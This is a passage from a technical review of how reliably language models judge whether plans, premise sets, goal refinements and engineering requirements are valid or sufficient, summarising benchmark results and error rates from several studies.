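| Mystery Blocksworld, five votes | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 | all |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 70% |
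| Mini-grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 79% |
| Mini-grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 30% |

In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages. In Mini-grid, a robot uses keys to find its way through rooms. The last five rows used neither votes nor worked examples of judging. For comparison, GPT-4's self-criticism in Blocksworld achieved about 32% of the possible gain.

The most surprising result is on Mystery Blocksworld, where the actions have misleading names. GPT-4 had rejected nearly every valid plan there, but Gemini's judgements helped the planner about as much as a sound checker's did (they came out half a point ahead, well within the margin of error). Most of the remaining failures were therefore the planner's. Checking each precondition against a written state seems to make the judge depend much less on familiar words.

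In this row, Gemini judged plans for the Mystery problems well, even though it solved only 22% of those problems at the first attempt. This weakens the common objection, raised in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), that a judge that hasn't proved better than the model it judges may be unable to solve the task itself, and so unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Finding a plan can require searching an enormous number of possibilities, whereas checking one only requires following it to the end. The objection is stronger when the judge has to do some searching of its own.

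Other models also improved. On the problems with 3–5 blocks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. The much smaller Gemma 2 27B improved modestly in Logistics and not at all in Blocksworld.

### How far this answers the earlier results

The DeepMind study differs from the GPT-4 studies in its model, notation and judging prompt, and its planning prompt included 16 solved examples instead of one. Two comparisons help separate the effects of these differences.

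Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompts from the GPT-4 studies. With the problems in English, self-criticism raised the score from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the problems in PDDL, it raised the score from 40.3% to 47.3%, or from 39.2% to 65.0% with step-by-step reasoning. So changing the model was not enough to make self-criticism work. The formal notation helped a lot, but it also improved the initial plans, since the scores before any criticism roughly doubled.

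The other comparison removes parts of the judging prompt and uses 1,000 problems with 3–7 blocks. Each row from the third onward omits one more part than the row above it. First attempts solved 55% to 57% of the problems in every run.

| Judging prompt | Final score | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Eight worked examples, five votes | 84.6 | 14,000 |
| Eight worked examples, two votes | 84.5 | 12,200 |
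| One verdict | 79.7 | 6,300 |
| No worked examples | 79.5 | 6,100 |
| No rules | 74.4 | 5,800 |
| No numbered steps | 64.0 | 4,100 |
| No instruction to verify each action | 57.5 | 3,400 |

The last prompt still tells the model to reason through the plan, but it barely improves on the first attempt. Nearly all of the gain therefore depends on telling the model how to check. Because the removals are cumulative, the table doesn't show the effect of removing only the instruction to verify each action from the full prompt.

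Two votes did as well as five. A tie counts as a rejection, so with two votes a plan passes only if the model accepts it both times. This strict rule suits the model, which usually errs by accepting plans it should reject.

Wrong acceptances were still the most frequent error, and wrong rejections were very rare. Bohnet and colleagues show this in charts without giving rates, but the number of calls allows a rough estimate. The zero-shot prompt (the fourth row) used 6,100 calls, which at two per round is about 3,050 plans. Of the 1,000 runs, 795 ended with a valid plan and 205 did not. If wrong rejections were negligible, the other 2,255 or so plans were invalid, and the judge accepted at most 205 of them, or 9%. The same calculation for the weakest prompt gives at most 38%, assuming the judge rarely rejected valid plans with that prompt as well.

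The earlier negative results therefore hold for the prompts that produced them, but they don't show that models cannot usefully judge their own plans. A sound checker is still useful, though. In the newer study, with 3–7 blocks and a single verdict, replacing the judge with VAL would have solved another 13% of the problems.

### Newer models as judges

A judge's error rates are easier to measure outside a loop. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) measured them this way for GPT-4o and GPT-5 in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, using plans from PlanBench, a set of planning tests written in English. They asked each model directly whether a plan was valid. They also had each model translate the plan into a formal model and its goal into temporal logic, so that a program called a model checker could determine the plan's validity.

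The paper reports accuracy, precision (the share of accepted plans that are valid) and recall (the share of valid plans that the judge accepts). Both error rates can be calculated from these three figures.

| | Accuracy | Wrong acceptance rate | Wrong rejection rate | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 80.4% | 2.9% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5, direct | 99.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, model checker | 52.1% | 40% | 54% | 35% |
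| GPT-5, model checker | 95.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% |

GPT-5 did this at its low reasoning setting. Its percentages are consistent with one mistake of each kind across 491 plans. If so, the true wrong acceptance rate could easily be 2%. PlanBench is also an old and narrow test. Most of its problems come from Blocksworld and its variants, and GPT-5 may have seen similar ones in training. Even so, GPT-5 judged plans very differently from GPT-4.

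Both language models judged plans less accurately when they used a model checker. The checker is sound, so the errors came from translating the plans into formal models. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan.

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test that IBM researchers built from 13 planning domains. They made faulty plans by inserting a malformed or impossible action, or by replacing the end of a valid plan with random actions that miss the goal. On yes-or-no questions about such plans, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-4o scored 61.5% and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 90.0%. When the models had to choose among four descriptions of a plan, GPT-4o scored 53.9% and o1-preview 63.1%. The paper reports only accuracy, so it is not clear which way the models erred.

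After training on eight of the domains, a small IBM model (8 billion parameters) correctly answered all the yes-or-no validation questions in those domains. In the five other domains, its score rose from 46% to 80%.

The successor test, *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), has a harder validation task, in which the model is given a plan and must name the first action that cannot be carried out. Of the models tested, o1-mini scored highest, at 78%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 130 items to newer open models in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Qwen3.5-27B got 93.1% right with reasoning, 96.2% with a memory of notes on earlier attempts, and 55.4% when it had to write a program to explore the possible states. On two other tasks, the researchers trace most failures of the program-writing method to programs that encoded the problem wrongly.

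This is good evidence that newer models can follow a plan and find the fault in it. But every item contains a fault, and this is stated in the question, so the task cannot measure how often a judge rejects a sound plan. It also doesn't directly measure how often a judge accepts a faulty one, because accepting the plan is not a possible answer.

Huang and colleagues did not test proprietary models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, partly because of the cost. A search found no study that reports both error rates for the strongest models of 2026, and none that breaks down a judge's errors by plan length. Huang and colleagues relate plan length to difficulty, but they pool all eight planning tasks, and the correlations are weak.

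A plan's length could greatly affect how reliably a model judges it. A judge with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly faulting each action would reject about 1% of valid ten-action plans and 39% of valid 500-action plans. Corrêa and colleagues report high scores on very large problems, but these don't show how length affects a model's judgment, because VAL did all the judging.

### One course of events or many

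Huang and colleagues' other tasks are closer to judging a refinement. In one, the model has to name a fact that can never become true from the current state. In another, it has to name a landmark, a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% on validation but 56.9% on the first of these tasks and 53.8% on the second. It scored 6.9% on a third task, naming an action that can never become possible.

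A statistical analysis of all the answers suggested two separate abilities. Larger models and more reasoning improved the ability to work out what an action requires and changes, but hardly improved the ability to survey what can happen across all possible sequences of actions. Giving Qwen a complete list of the reachable states raised its score on the first of these tasks from 56.9% to 70.0%, so it could make some use of a survey it could not produce itself.

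Validating a plan mainly requires the first ability, because there is only one course of events to follow. Looking for a counterexample to a refinement seems closer to the second, so a high score on validating plans may be weak evidence of how well a model would judge subgoals.

The comparison is limited because all these models were fairly small and had to produce their own answers, whereas a judge of subgoals usually answers yes or no. On yes-or-no questions, the models averaged 77% on reachable facts and 78% on landmarks when they reasoned first, against 29% on each when the questions were open-ended. Lucky guesses explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

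Agents also do badly at recognizing when no plan exists, which is another claim about every possible course of events. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten unsolvable tasks among 50, and the systems it tested recognized them in under 10% of attempts. Adding a critic to an agent did not improve its results. However, the study mostly covers writing and carrying out plans, and at least one of its four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was old and small.

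### What the judge has to know about each step

Checking a plan action by action requires the preconditions and effects of every action to be stated explicitly, but they can be in English instead of PDDL. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave their agents descriptions in ordinary English, including a rule that a server may take on a new load only if its current load is below its capacity. GPT-5 also judged PlanBench's English plans almost perfectly.

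Removing the rules from Gemini's judging prompt lowered its score by only five points, but Blocksworld is one of the best-known examples in artificial intelligence, and Gemini had surely been trained on its rules many times. The small drop therefore doesn't show that a capable model could supply unpublished rules, such as those for one company's approval process or a particular dinner party.

Subgoals written in prose usually name a result but not its preconditions or other effects. "Cook the meal" leaves out that cooking requires ingredients and that the food will be cold two hours later. A judge can supply the missing preconditions and effects and check them carefully, but its verdict will depend on which ones it supplies. If it omits guests from the preconditions for a dinner party, it won't detect that a plan fails to invite them.

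Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GNNVerifier* that models judging plans in prose mistake fluent descriptions for correct steps and overlook missing ones. In their example, a plan sends a poster and a chart to each other's tools, an error that is hard to notice when reading the steps separately. Their own checker uses explicit information about each tool's input and output types, but these are only a small part of an action's preconditions and effects. To create faulty plans for training, Hao and colleagues delete steps in ways that keep the remaining types matched, so a check of the types alone would accept all of these plans.

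The procedure can also hide a missing subgoal, because the judge carries forward every fact that an action doesn't explicitly change. After the first action in the Gemini example, the judge writes that "other facts from the initial state remain unchanged", which is correct in Blocksworld. In the railway refinement, the train is on block 4, and the signal subgoal turns the signal into block 5 to "go". A judge following the same procedure would record the new signal and keep the train on block 4. The conditions of the moving subgoal would then hold, the train would move to block 5, and the judge would accept the refinement. This assumes that the train stays on block 4 while it waits, which the missing third subgoal was supposed to guarantee.

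## Judging whether premises jointly support a conclusion

An argument in ordinary language is structured like a refinement, with premises as the subgoals and the conclusion as the parent goal. A judge has to decide whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion. Unlike a Blocksworld problem, an everyday argument leaves most of its background unstated, so the judge also has to decide which unstated assumptions to allow.

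The most direct test of this judgment is RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), a dataset introduced in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024). It contains about 1,000 decompositions, each consisting of a statement and two or three premises that GPT-4 or ChatGPT proposed as a way to prove it. Experts scored whether the premises were enough.

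### Relevant, acceptable and sufficient

The criteria come from informal logic, which studies arguments as people actually make them. In 1977 the philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair set out three requirements for a good argument:

- Relevance: the truth of each premise makes a difference to the truth of the conclusion. "Birds have wings" is more relevant to "birds can fly" than "the earth has oxygen" is, although birds do need oxygen.
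- Acceptability: each premise deserves belief, either because it is true or because both sides accept it.
- Sufficiency: the premises together supply all the grounds that make it reasonable to believe the conclusion.

Sufficiency corresponds to completeness in KAOS but is a weaker standard, since Johnson and Blair require only that the premises make it reasonable to believe the conclusion. Blair later described sufficiency as a placeholder for whatever standard suits the situation.

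Weir and colleagues added redundancy as a criterion. A premise is redundant if removing it alone leaves the conclusion just as well supported. This is essentially the KAOS test for minimality. If two premises paraphrase each other, both are relevant but one is redundant.

Premises can do well on all the individual criteria and still not be enough. One RDTE item comes from a quiz question about the 2005 film *Remedy*, which featured Frank Vincent, an actor from *The Sopranos* and several mob movies by an "acclaimed director" whom the reader has to name. The statement to be proved gives the director as Ralph De Vito. (The question surely has Martin Scorsese in mind, who is another of the options.) GPT proposed three premises:

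1. Vincent was in *Remedy*.
2. Vincent was in *The Sopranos* and several mob movies.
3. De Vito directed several mob movies.

The experts gave every premise full marks for relevance and for adding new information, but the set scored only 3 out of 5 for sufficiency. No premise links De Vito's mob movies to Vincent's. If De Vito made his without Vincent, and Vincent acted in other people's, all three premises are true and the conclusion is false. Checking the premises one at a time would not reveal this gap, and the repeated phrase "several mob movies" makes it easy to miss.

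### Where the experts drew the line

Using a scale from 1 to 5, four of the paper's authors rated each premise for relevance, redundancy and, in the science items, factual truth, and then rated the whole set for sufficiency. A set passed if its sufficiency score was 4 or 5. A list of more than 30 questions linked the sufficiency score to the other ratings.

If a set of premises is missing a fact, it can still score 4 as long as a ten-year-old would fill in that fact from the context. Otherwise, it can score at most 3. The child's common sense plays the role that domain assumptions play in KAOS.

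The worked examples for GPT-4 show the effect. The premises "armour is made of metal" and "metal conducts electricity" score 5 as support for the conclusion that a suit of armour conducts electricity, although a strict logician would also want a premise saying that an object conducts electricity if its material does. Another decomposition includes that premise but omits that armour is made of metal, and it scores 3.

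The rubric also lowers the sufficiency score for faults that have no bearing on KAOS completeness. A set with one false premise scores 3, even if the conclusion would follow were the premise true. "The Earth is an object" and "the Moon is an object" score 5 as a proof that both are objects. Adding a third premise about gravitational force lowers the score to 3, although the conclusion still follows. A set can therefore fail RDTE even though its premises are sufficient. *VeriCoT* (2025), a method for checking a model's reasoning, uses logic to test whether premises support a step and separately asks a language model whether the premises are believable.

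In RDTE, 27% of the decompositions passed. At least one premise was irrelevant in 49% of them and redundant in 36%. The sample deliberately includes attempts to prove wrong answers, and none of those passed in the science half, so GPT-4 and ChatGPT probably did better than 27% when the statement was true.

### How far the experts agreed

Two experts scored each item and agreed on 79% of items before discussing any. Agreement was 70% and 61% on two earlier datasets of decompositions.

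Raw agreement is hard to interpret on its own. Two people who each pass 90% of items at random will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. RDTE's alpha is 0.53, which means that the experts disagreed 47% as often as chance would predict. That is higher than the earlier datasets' alphas of 0.34 and 0.31, but below 0.667, which Klaus Krippendorff suggested as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions.

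Weir and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to slips, such as overlooking one of the 30 questions, and settled them by discussion. The earlier projects gave annotators much vaguer instructions, asking only whether the reasoning went wrong. A detailed rubric probably helps people agree, but we can't tell how much from this comparison because the items and annotators also differed. The RDTE experts also wrote the rubric together, and people who didn't help write it might apply it less consistently.

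### How the judges scored

The judges' task was to predict whether a decomposition had passed. Their score, F0.5, combines precision and recall, with the experts' verdicts as the answer key:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The score gives precision more weight than recall because a wrong acceptance leads a reasoning system to try to prove premises that can't establish the conclusion. Scores run from 0 to 100. The error rates below are estimates from precision and recall, assuming that 27% of items passed in each half of the dataset. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for science questions and the second is for questions about Wikipedia articles.

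| Judge | F0.5 | Wrong acceptance rate | Wrong rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rubric and examples | 59 / 53 | 27% / 28% | 10% / 26% |
| GPT-4, rubric only | 58 / 49 | 15% / 25% | 43% / 40% |
| GPT-4, simpler prompt from earlier work | 44 / 48 | 40% / 47% | 28% / 5% |
| ChatGPT, rubric and examples | 36 / 35 | 80% / 82% | 3% / 5% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4's labels | 66 / 56 | 10% / 16% | 43% / 44% |

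A judge that accepted every set would score about 32, so ChatGPT barely distinguished the sets that the experts had passed from those they had failed. When the simpler prompt asked GPT-4 whether the conclusion "reasonably follows" from the facts, it accepted many more of the sets that the experts had failed, as you would expect if it was answering the everyday question. Some of those acceptances may be correct by that standard, since the prompt didn't mention redundancy.

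Weir and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on thousands of judgements by GPT-4, and it then outscored GPT-4. But its advantage depends on the metric. RoBERTa accepted fewer bad premise sets but rejected far more good ones. If precision and recall counted equally, GPT-4 with examples would score higher on both halves.

The cut-off matters at least as much. GPT-4 scored sets from 1 to 5, as the experts did, but in the table only a 5 counts as acceptance because that cut-off worked best. If a 4 also counted, as it did for the experts, GPT-4 with the rubric alone would wrongly reject none of the good science sets, but its wrong acceptance rate would rise from about 15% to 58%.

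Weir and colleagues write that the models fall short of human performance, but they give no human F0.5. They report that the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and the experts' was 0.61 on the science half and 0.44 on the Wikipedia half, where 1 would mean the same order. For a rough comparison, the experts' 79% agreement implies that each expert matched the final label on about 88% of items, if their errors were independent. GPT-4 with examples matched it on about 77% of the science items and 72% of the Wikipedia items, while rejecting every item would have matched it on 73%.

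### What better judging did for a reasoning system

The decompositions came from TREEWISE, a system that answers multiple-choice questions by trying to prove each option. If no document supports a statement directly, ChatGPT proposes about 40 decompositions of it. Classifiers discard the ones they label insufficient, and TREEWISE then tries to prove the premises of the rest in the same way. A finished proof is a tree much like a KAOS goal model, with documents supporting the statements at the bottom.

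Weir and colleagues ran TREEWISE with two sets of classifiers. One set had learned from GPT-4's RDTE judgements, and the other had not.

| Questions | Correct answers, without | Correct answers, with | Tree integrity, without | Tree integrity, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, from a curated list of facts | 72.8% | 79.2% | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| Science, from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 73.2% | 71.9 | 74.7 |
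| HotpotQA, from Wikipedia | 46.1% | 51.3% | 62.9 | 66.6 |

Tree integrity is the score of the weakest step in a proof. GPT-4 assigned these scores using the RDTE rubric, so some of that improvement may only show that the classifiers had learned GPT-4's preferences. The gains in correct answers don't have this problem, but they are modest (between 14 and 22 extra questions per test), and one of two simpler systems got worse on HotpotQA with the new classifiers. Correct answers are also an indirect measure of the proofs, because a system can choose the right option even when its proof is bad.

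### Filling the gap without noticing

RDTE's mixed definition of failure makes it hard to tell what the judges missed. *InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) later isolated missing premises by randomly deleting some from sets that were supposed to support a statement. It also added distracting premises to other copies of the sets. The judge had to say whether each set entailed the statement.

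Extra premises made little difference, but the judges often failed to detect deleted ones. In the table, the wrong acceptance rate is for sets with premises deleted, and the wrong rejection rate is for the original sets. The first pair of columns covers school science, and the second covers MuSiQue, a collection of multi-step questions on more obscure facts. The last judge is a small classifier trained specifically on entailment.

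| Judge | Science: wrong acceptance | Science: wrong rejection | MuSiQue: wrong acceptance | MuSiQue: wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 83% | 0.3% | 13% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 3% | 16% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 15% | 2% | 69% |
| Entailment classifier | 21% | 13% | 5% | 52% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models "rationalize", supplying what is missing from their own knowledge. The contrast between the columns fits this. GPT-4o knows perfectly well that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer, so it tends to accept that conclusion from almost any premises. It is much less likely to know which three carmakers opened American plants in 1981, and there it rejected half of the good sets. (Cheng and colleagues point instead to the simpler language of the science items, which could also contribute.)

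The results in the science columns are worrying for checking subgoals. A parent goal usually sounds achievable and its subgoals sound sensible, so a judge may overlook a missing subgoal because the goal already seems likely to be met.

However, some of these wrong acceptances are only wrong on a very strict reading. The full proof about the northern hemisphere has three premises:

1. The northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth.
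2. A place gets the most sunlight when it is in summer.
3. A hemisphere of the earth is a place.

In the published example, Claude 3 Sonnet accepted the conclusion when only the first premise remained, which is plainly a mistake. But if the random deletion had removed only the third premise, the answer key would still have listed the set as incomplete, even though RDTE's ten-year-old would have no trouble drawing the conclusion from the remaining premises.

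*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) found the same tendency in newer models, using puzzles generated from formal logic. One puzzle included the rule that if a facility is operational and has dispensers, a certain condition is under control. A model's proof cited the two facts and drew the conclusion without citing the rule. A theorem prover rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The conclusion was true because the puzzle contained the rule, and the only error was failing to cite it. That omission might be forgivable in a proof, but in a list of subgoals, the missing premise could be a task that nobody has taken on.

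The judges also made the opposite mistake of rejecting valid reasoning. In another proof, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected a step that considered two possible cases and drew the same conclusion from each. The step is valid, but it combines several inferences. One would expect both mistakes from a judge that reads the way people do.

Even with a reference proof to compare against, DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts on single steps matched those of human experts only 77% of the time overall, compared with 87% for its reasoning version and 86% for Gemini 3 Pro. Agreement rose to 98–99% when a language model only translated the steps and the theorem prover checked them. In the previous section, by contrast, adding a model checker made verdicts on plans worse. The difference is probably because Wu and colleagues wrote their puzzles by turning formulas into English, which made the sentences easy to turn back.

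### Verdicts on parts and on the whole

A judge that overlooks a gap in a whole argument might notice it if asked whether the premises support each part of the conclusion. Checking each premise separately can't reveal what is missing, as the Frank Vincent example shows. In that example, the premises support "Vincent was in *Remedy*" but not "Vincent was in several mob movies by De Vito", so asking about the second claim directly reveals the gap.

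For this to work, the judge's answers about the parts have to be reliable and consistent with each other. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, tested six models on 1,000 picture captions paired with hypotheses. One caption describes two young men climbing a tree, and its hypothesis is that two brothers are climbing the tree to fetch their Frisbee. They split each hypothesis into simple claims, such as that the two people are brothers and that they want a Frisbee. If a caption entails the whole hypothesis, it must entail every part. If it contradicts the whole, it must contradict at least one part, and if it does neither, it must leave at least one part open.

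The models' verdicts obeyed these rules for 74% to 88% of the hypotheses, with GPT-4o the most consistent. All six models were less consistent when their verdict on the whole was wrong, and for the smallest, Llama 3 8B, consistency fell from 88% to 41%. Inconsistent verdicts on the parts and the whole are therefore a useful warning sign. Consistent verdicts are only weak evidence that the model judged the whole correctly, since GPT-4o was consistent in 75% of the cases where it had judged the whole incorrectly.

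Every model was less accurate when its verdicts on the parts were combined than when it was asked about the whole. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.9%. A model that has to answer several questions correctly has more chances to make a mistake, and some of the parts read strangely out of context.

In a related test, Srikanth and Rudinger added a new fact and asked whether it made the hypothesis more or less likely. GPT-4o judged 93% of the whole hypotheses correctly but only 77% of their parts. When it misjudged the part most directly relevant to the new fact, it still got the whole right 76% of the time. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the model found the right reason, as was also true of GPT-4's rejections of bad plans.

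*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) provides some further evidence for this. It tested judges on claims with evidence both for and against. The judges could often spot the conflict when asked about it separately, but their overall verdict still favored one side. Making each judge list the evidence for and against before giving its verdict corrected between 42% and 55% of these mistakes, but also made the judges see conflicts that weren't there. Much of the change came from judges answering "conflicting" more often in general, not from getting better at telling which claims had conflicting evidence.

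All these tests split the conclusion or sort the evidence. None checks whether a judge that accepts every refinement in a goal tree would also accept the bottom goals as a way of achieving the top one. That would be the most useful consistency check for an engineer.

### Accuracy when people disagree

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with an answer key, but competent people disagree about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In one example from *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the premise is that technological advances "generally come in waves", and the hypothesis is that advances in electronics come in waves. Of 100 annotators, 82 said the premise entails the hypothesis, 17 said it neither entails nor contradicts it, and one saw a contradiction.

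The usual explanation is that people differed over how electronics relates to technological advances. But "generally" also allows exceptions, and electronics could be one of them, so the 17 are right by the KAOS standard. If the answer key followed the majority, a strict judge would lose a mark here and a judge that reads like most people would gain one. A high score against majority labels may even indicate that a model is unsuited to checking requirements.

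*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a line of research that treats such disagreement as information about how people interpret a text, instead of as noise. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders on a range of text-labelling tasks. The models agreed with the coders much less on texts that had divided the coders, and they also disagreed more with each other on those texts. Part of a judge's measured error rate may therefore come from unclear questions.

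It's often impossible to tell how much a judgment of argument quality depends on sufficiency, which is whether the premises together give enough support for the conclusion. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026), 12 open models chose the better of two arguments, partly on the basis of sufficiency. The best model's agreement with the human choices, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. But only one person labelled each pair, so nobody knows how closely a second person would have agreed with the first.

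Agreement between two models doesn't establish that their judgements are correct. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) questioned nine models about their reasoning on moral dilemmas and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Most failures were of sufficiency, while the failure rate for relevance was below 0.5% for every model. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether an answer failed on any criterion. Since only about 18% of the judgements were failures, chance alone would produce about 70% agreement, and the equivalent of alpha is roughly 0.65. That is higher than the RDTE experts' 0.53, but people reviewed only the cases where the judges disagreed, so they would not have caught a gap that both judges missed.

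Sufficiency is still not a matter of taste. People who disagree about the electronics example would probably agree about the Frank Vincent example once someone pointed out the gap. They need to settle which unstated facts a judge may use, and RDTE's ten-year-old standard is one way to do that. An engineer checking subgoals would want a different rule, one that doesn't penalize superfluous premises and leaves far less to common sense.

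Another option is to have the model write down the facts it relies on. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes a system that generates an argument's unstated intermediate premises, translates everything into logic and tests whether the conclusion follows. Spelling out more steps made its verdicts more accurate. For the train refinement, such a system might write "a waiting train stays on its block". An engineer could then decide whether that is a fact about trains or a subgoal that somebody still has to achieve.

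## Judging engineers' goal models and safety arguments

Engineers write two kinds of document whose parts should together be sufficient for a goal or claim. A goal model, such as one written with the KAOS method, breaks down what a system should achieve into subgoals. An assurance case is an argument that a system is safe, secure or reliable enough to use. Researchers have tried language models on both, but these documents are seldom labelled for whether their parts are sufficient, so most of the studies measure something easier to score.

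### Accuracy on single links

In *Generative Goal Modeling*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) had GPT-4o build goal models from interviews in which students asked each other how they used web applications such as email or online shops. GPT-4o extracted the goals from each interview, then received them as Python code and added a line wherever one goal refined another. Ten attempts at each of 15 interviews produced 150 goal models with 2,372 refinement links in total.

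To check the links, Sharfuddin and Breaux mixed pairs of goals that GPT-4o had linked with pairs that it hadn't, and labelled the pairs by hand. On the first 50 pairs, the two authors' agreement was only 0.288 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha. They discussed their disagreements and wrote four rules:

- If one goal describes an activity in broader terms than another, the narrower goal refines it.
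- If one goal is a step in a process that another goal describes, the step refines the process.
- If one goal describes something people do in the world and another describes how the system supports it, the second refines the first.
- If two goals describe the same action, they are equivalent.

With these rules, kappa on another 50 pairs was 0.711. One author then labelled the rest, which gave 550 pairs in all.

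| | Refinement | No refinement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o linked the pair | 227 | 73 | 300 |
| GPT-4o did not link it | 80 | 170 | 250 |

GPT-4o judged 72.2% of the pairs correctly. About three quarters of its links were correct, and about a third of the pairs it left unlinked should have had a link. Its wrong acceptance rate is 30% in this sample but would be lower across a whole goal model, because the sample contains an unusually large share of linked pairs. Thirty goals form 435 pairs, most of which have no link.

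Most of the false links (65 of 73) joined goals that only complement each other, such as booking flights early to save money and checking that the flights fit the traveller's schedule. The missing links all ran from a specific goal to a broader one. For example, GPT-4o did not link frequent notifications about rain to timely and accurate weather information.

In another 35 cases GPT-4o reversed the link between the goals, for instance by treating an integrated communication system as a way of sharing documents with teammates. The accuracy figure seems not to count these reversals as errors. A pair counted as a refinement if either goal refined the other, and the 73 false links match the number of linked pairs in which the labellers saw no relation. If the reversals counted as errors, accuracy would be about 66%.

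Even a perfect score on this test would not show that any parent goal had enough subgoals. In the railway example, the signal subgoal and the moving subgoal both serve the parent goal, so a model that linked them both to it would get full marks. The waiting subgoal is missing from the list, so it can't appear in any pair.

Sharfuddin and Breaux say their definition covers only OR-refinements, in which each subgoal is an alternative that would achieve the parent by itself. It excludes AND-refinements, in which the parent needs all the subgoals. Their rule about steps doesn't quite fit this definition, since one step rarely completes a process. In practice, a "true" label seems to mean that one goal serves another in some way.

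An earlier paper on household robots by the same authors, *Language models are robotic planners* (Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2024), came closer to testing sufficiency. It had GPT-4 and related models write refinements as C++ code, in a notation that can mark a refinement "complete", meaning that no subgoal is missing. The example in the prompt carried this marker, and the model's published reply repeats it. But the score measured only the steps' overlap with a program written by a person. GPT-4 scored 94% across 20 tasks. One human program for opening the bathroom window has four steps: walk to the bathroom, walk to the window, find the window and open it. A program that left out the last step would still score 75%.

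More elaborate systems can also miss an absent subgoal. In *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiate over requirements and arrange the accepted ones in a KAOS goal graph. Later checks cover the graph's structure and its compliance with standards, but a graph could pass both with a subgoal missing.

### Whether requirements cover a higher-level requirement

Standards for safety-critical systems require a review of whether the low-level requirements together cover each high-level one. This is close to judging whether subgoals jointly achieve a goal. Preda, Mashkoor and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this kind of review in *Supporting High-Level to Low-Level Requirements Coverage Reviewing with Large Language Models* (2024).

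The task may be easier than judging a refinement by the KAOS standard. Preda and colleagues describe the aim as putting every important aspect of the high-level requirement into some low-level requirement, so a judge can check each phrase of the high-level text for a match in the low-level requirements. That method would miss the gap in the railway refinement, because "the train reaches the next block" doesn't mention waiting.

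Other studies test judgments about one requirement at a time. *TVR* (2025) reports 98.87% accuracy in deciding whether a single link between a stakeholder's requirement and a system requirement for a car is valid, compared with 72.2% for GPT-4o. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, lists just one study in which models judged whether a system specification fulfils its requirements.

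The instructions in such studies can include an assumption that a strict judge would question. *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification* (2025) includes guidelines for deciding whether a system description fulfils a requirement. They tell the model to answer "no" if the chain of inference is incomplete. But if a requirement demands a capability "throughout the mission duration" and there is no other objective way to measure this, the model should assume that the capability lasts, provided that the system has it at all. In KAOS terms, this adds a domain assumption that whatever is true now will stay true. The first railway refinement failed because nobody had secured an assumption of that kind.

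Even recent models miss many flaws in requirements. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, tested ten models on 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three evaluators on the research team agreed on an answer key, using criteria from the International Council on Systems Engineering. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, found a median of 33% of the flaws over 100 runs and raised false alarms on 11% of the sound entries. A typical run therefore raised about 20 flags, half of them correct, and missed about 20 of the 30 flaws. (The abstract gives 47% as the best Claude model's detection rate, but in the results that figure belongs to GPT-5, which also had more false alarms, at 24%.)

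One criterion is completeness, meaning that a requirement specifies enough to meet the need or higher-level requirement behind it. Opus missed half of the incomplete requirements in the median run, and anywhere from none to all of them in other runs. But the sample is tiny. The median false-alarm rate of 9% suggests one false alarm among 11 complete requirements, which would leave only two incomplete ones out of 13. Opus also never detected an unnecessary requirement, though the answer key probably contains only one.

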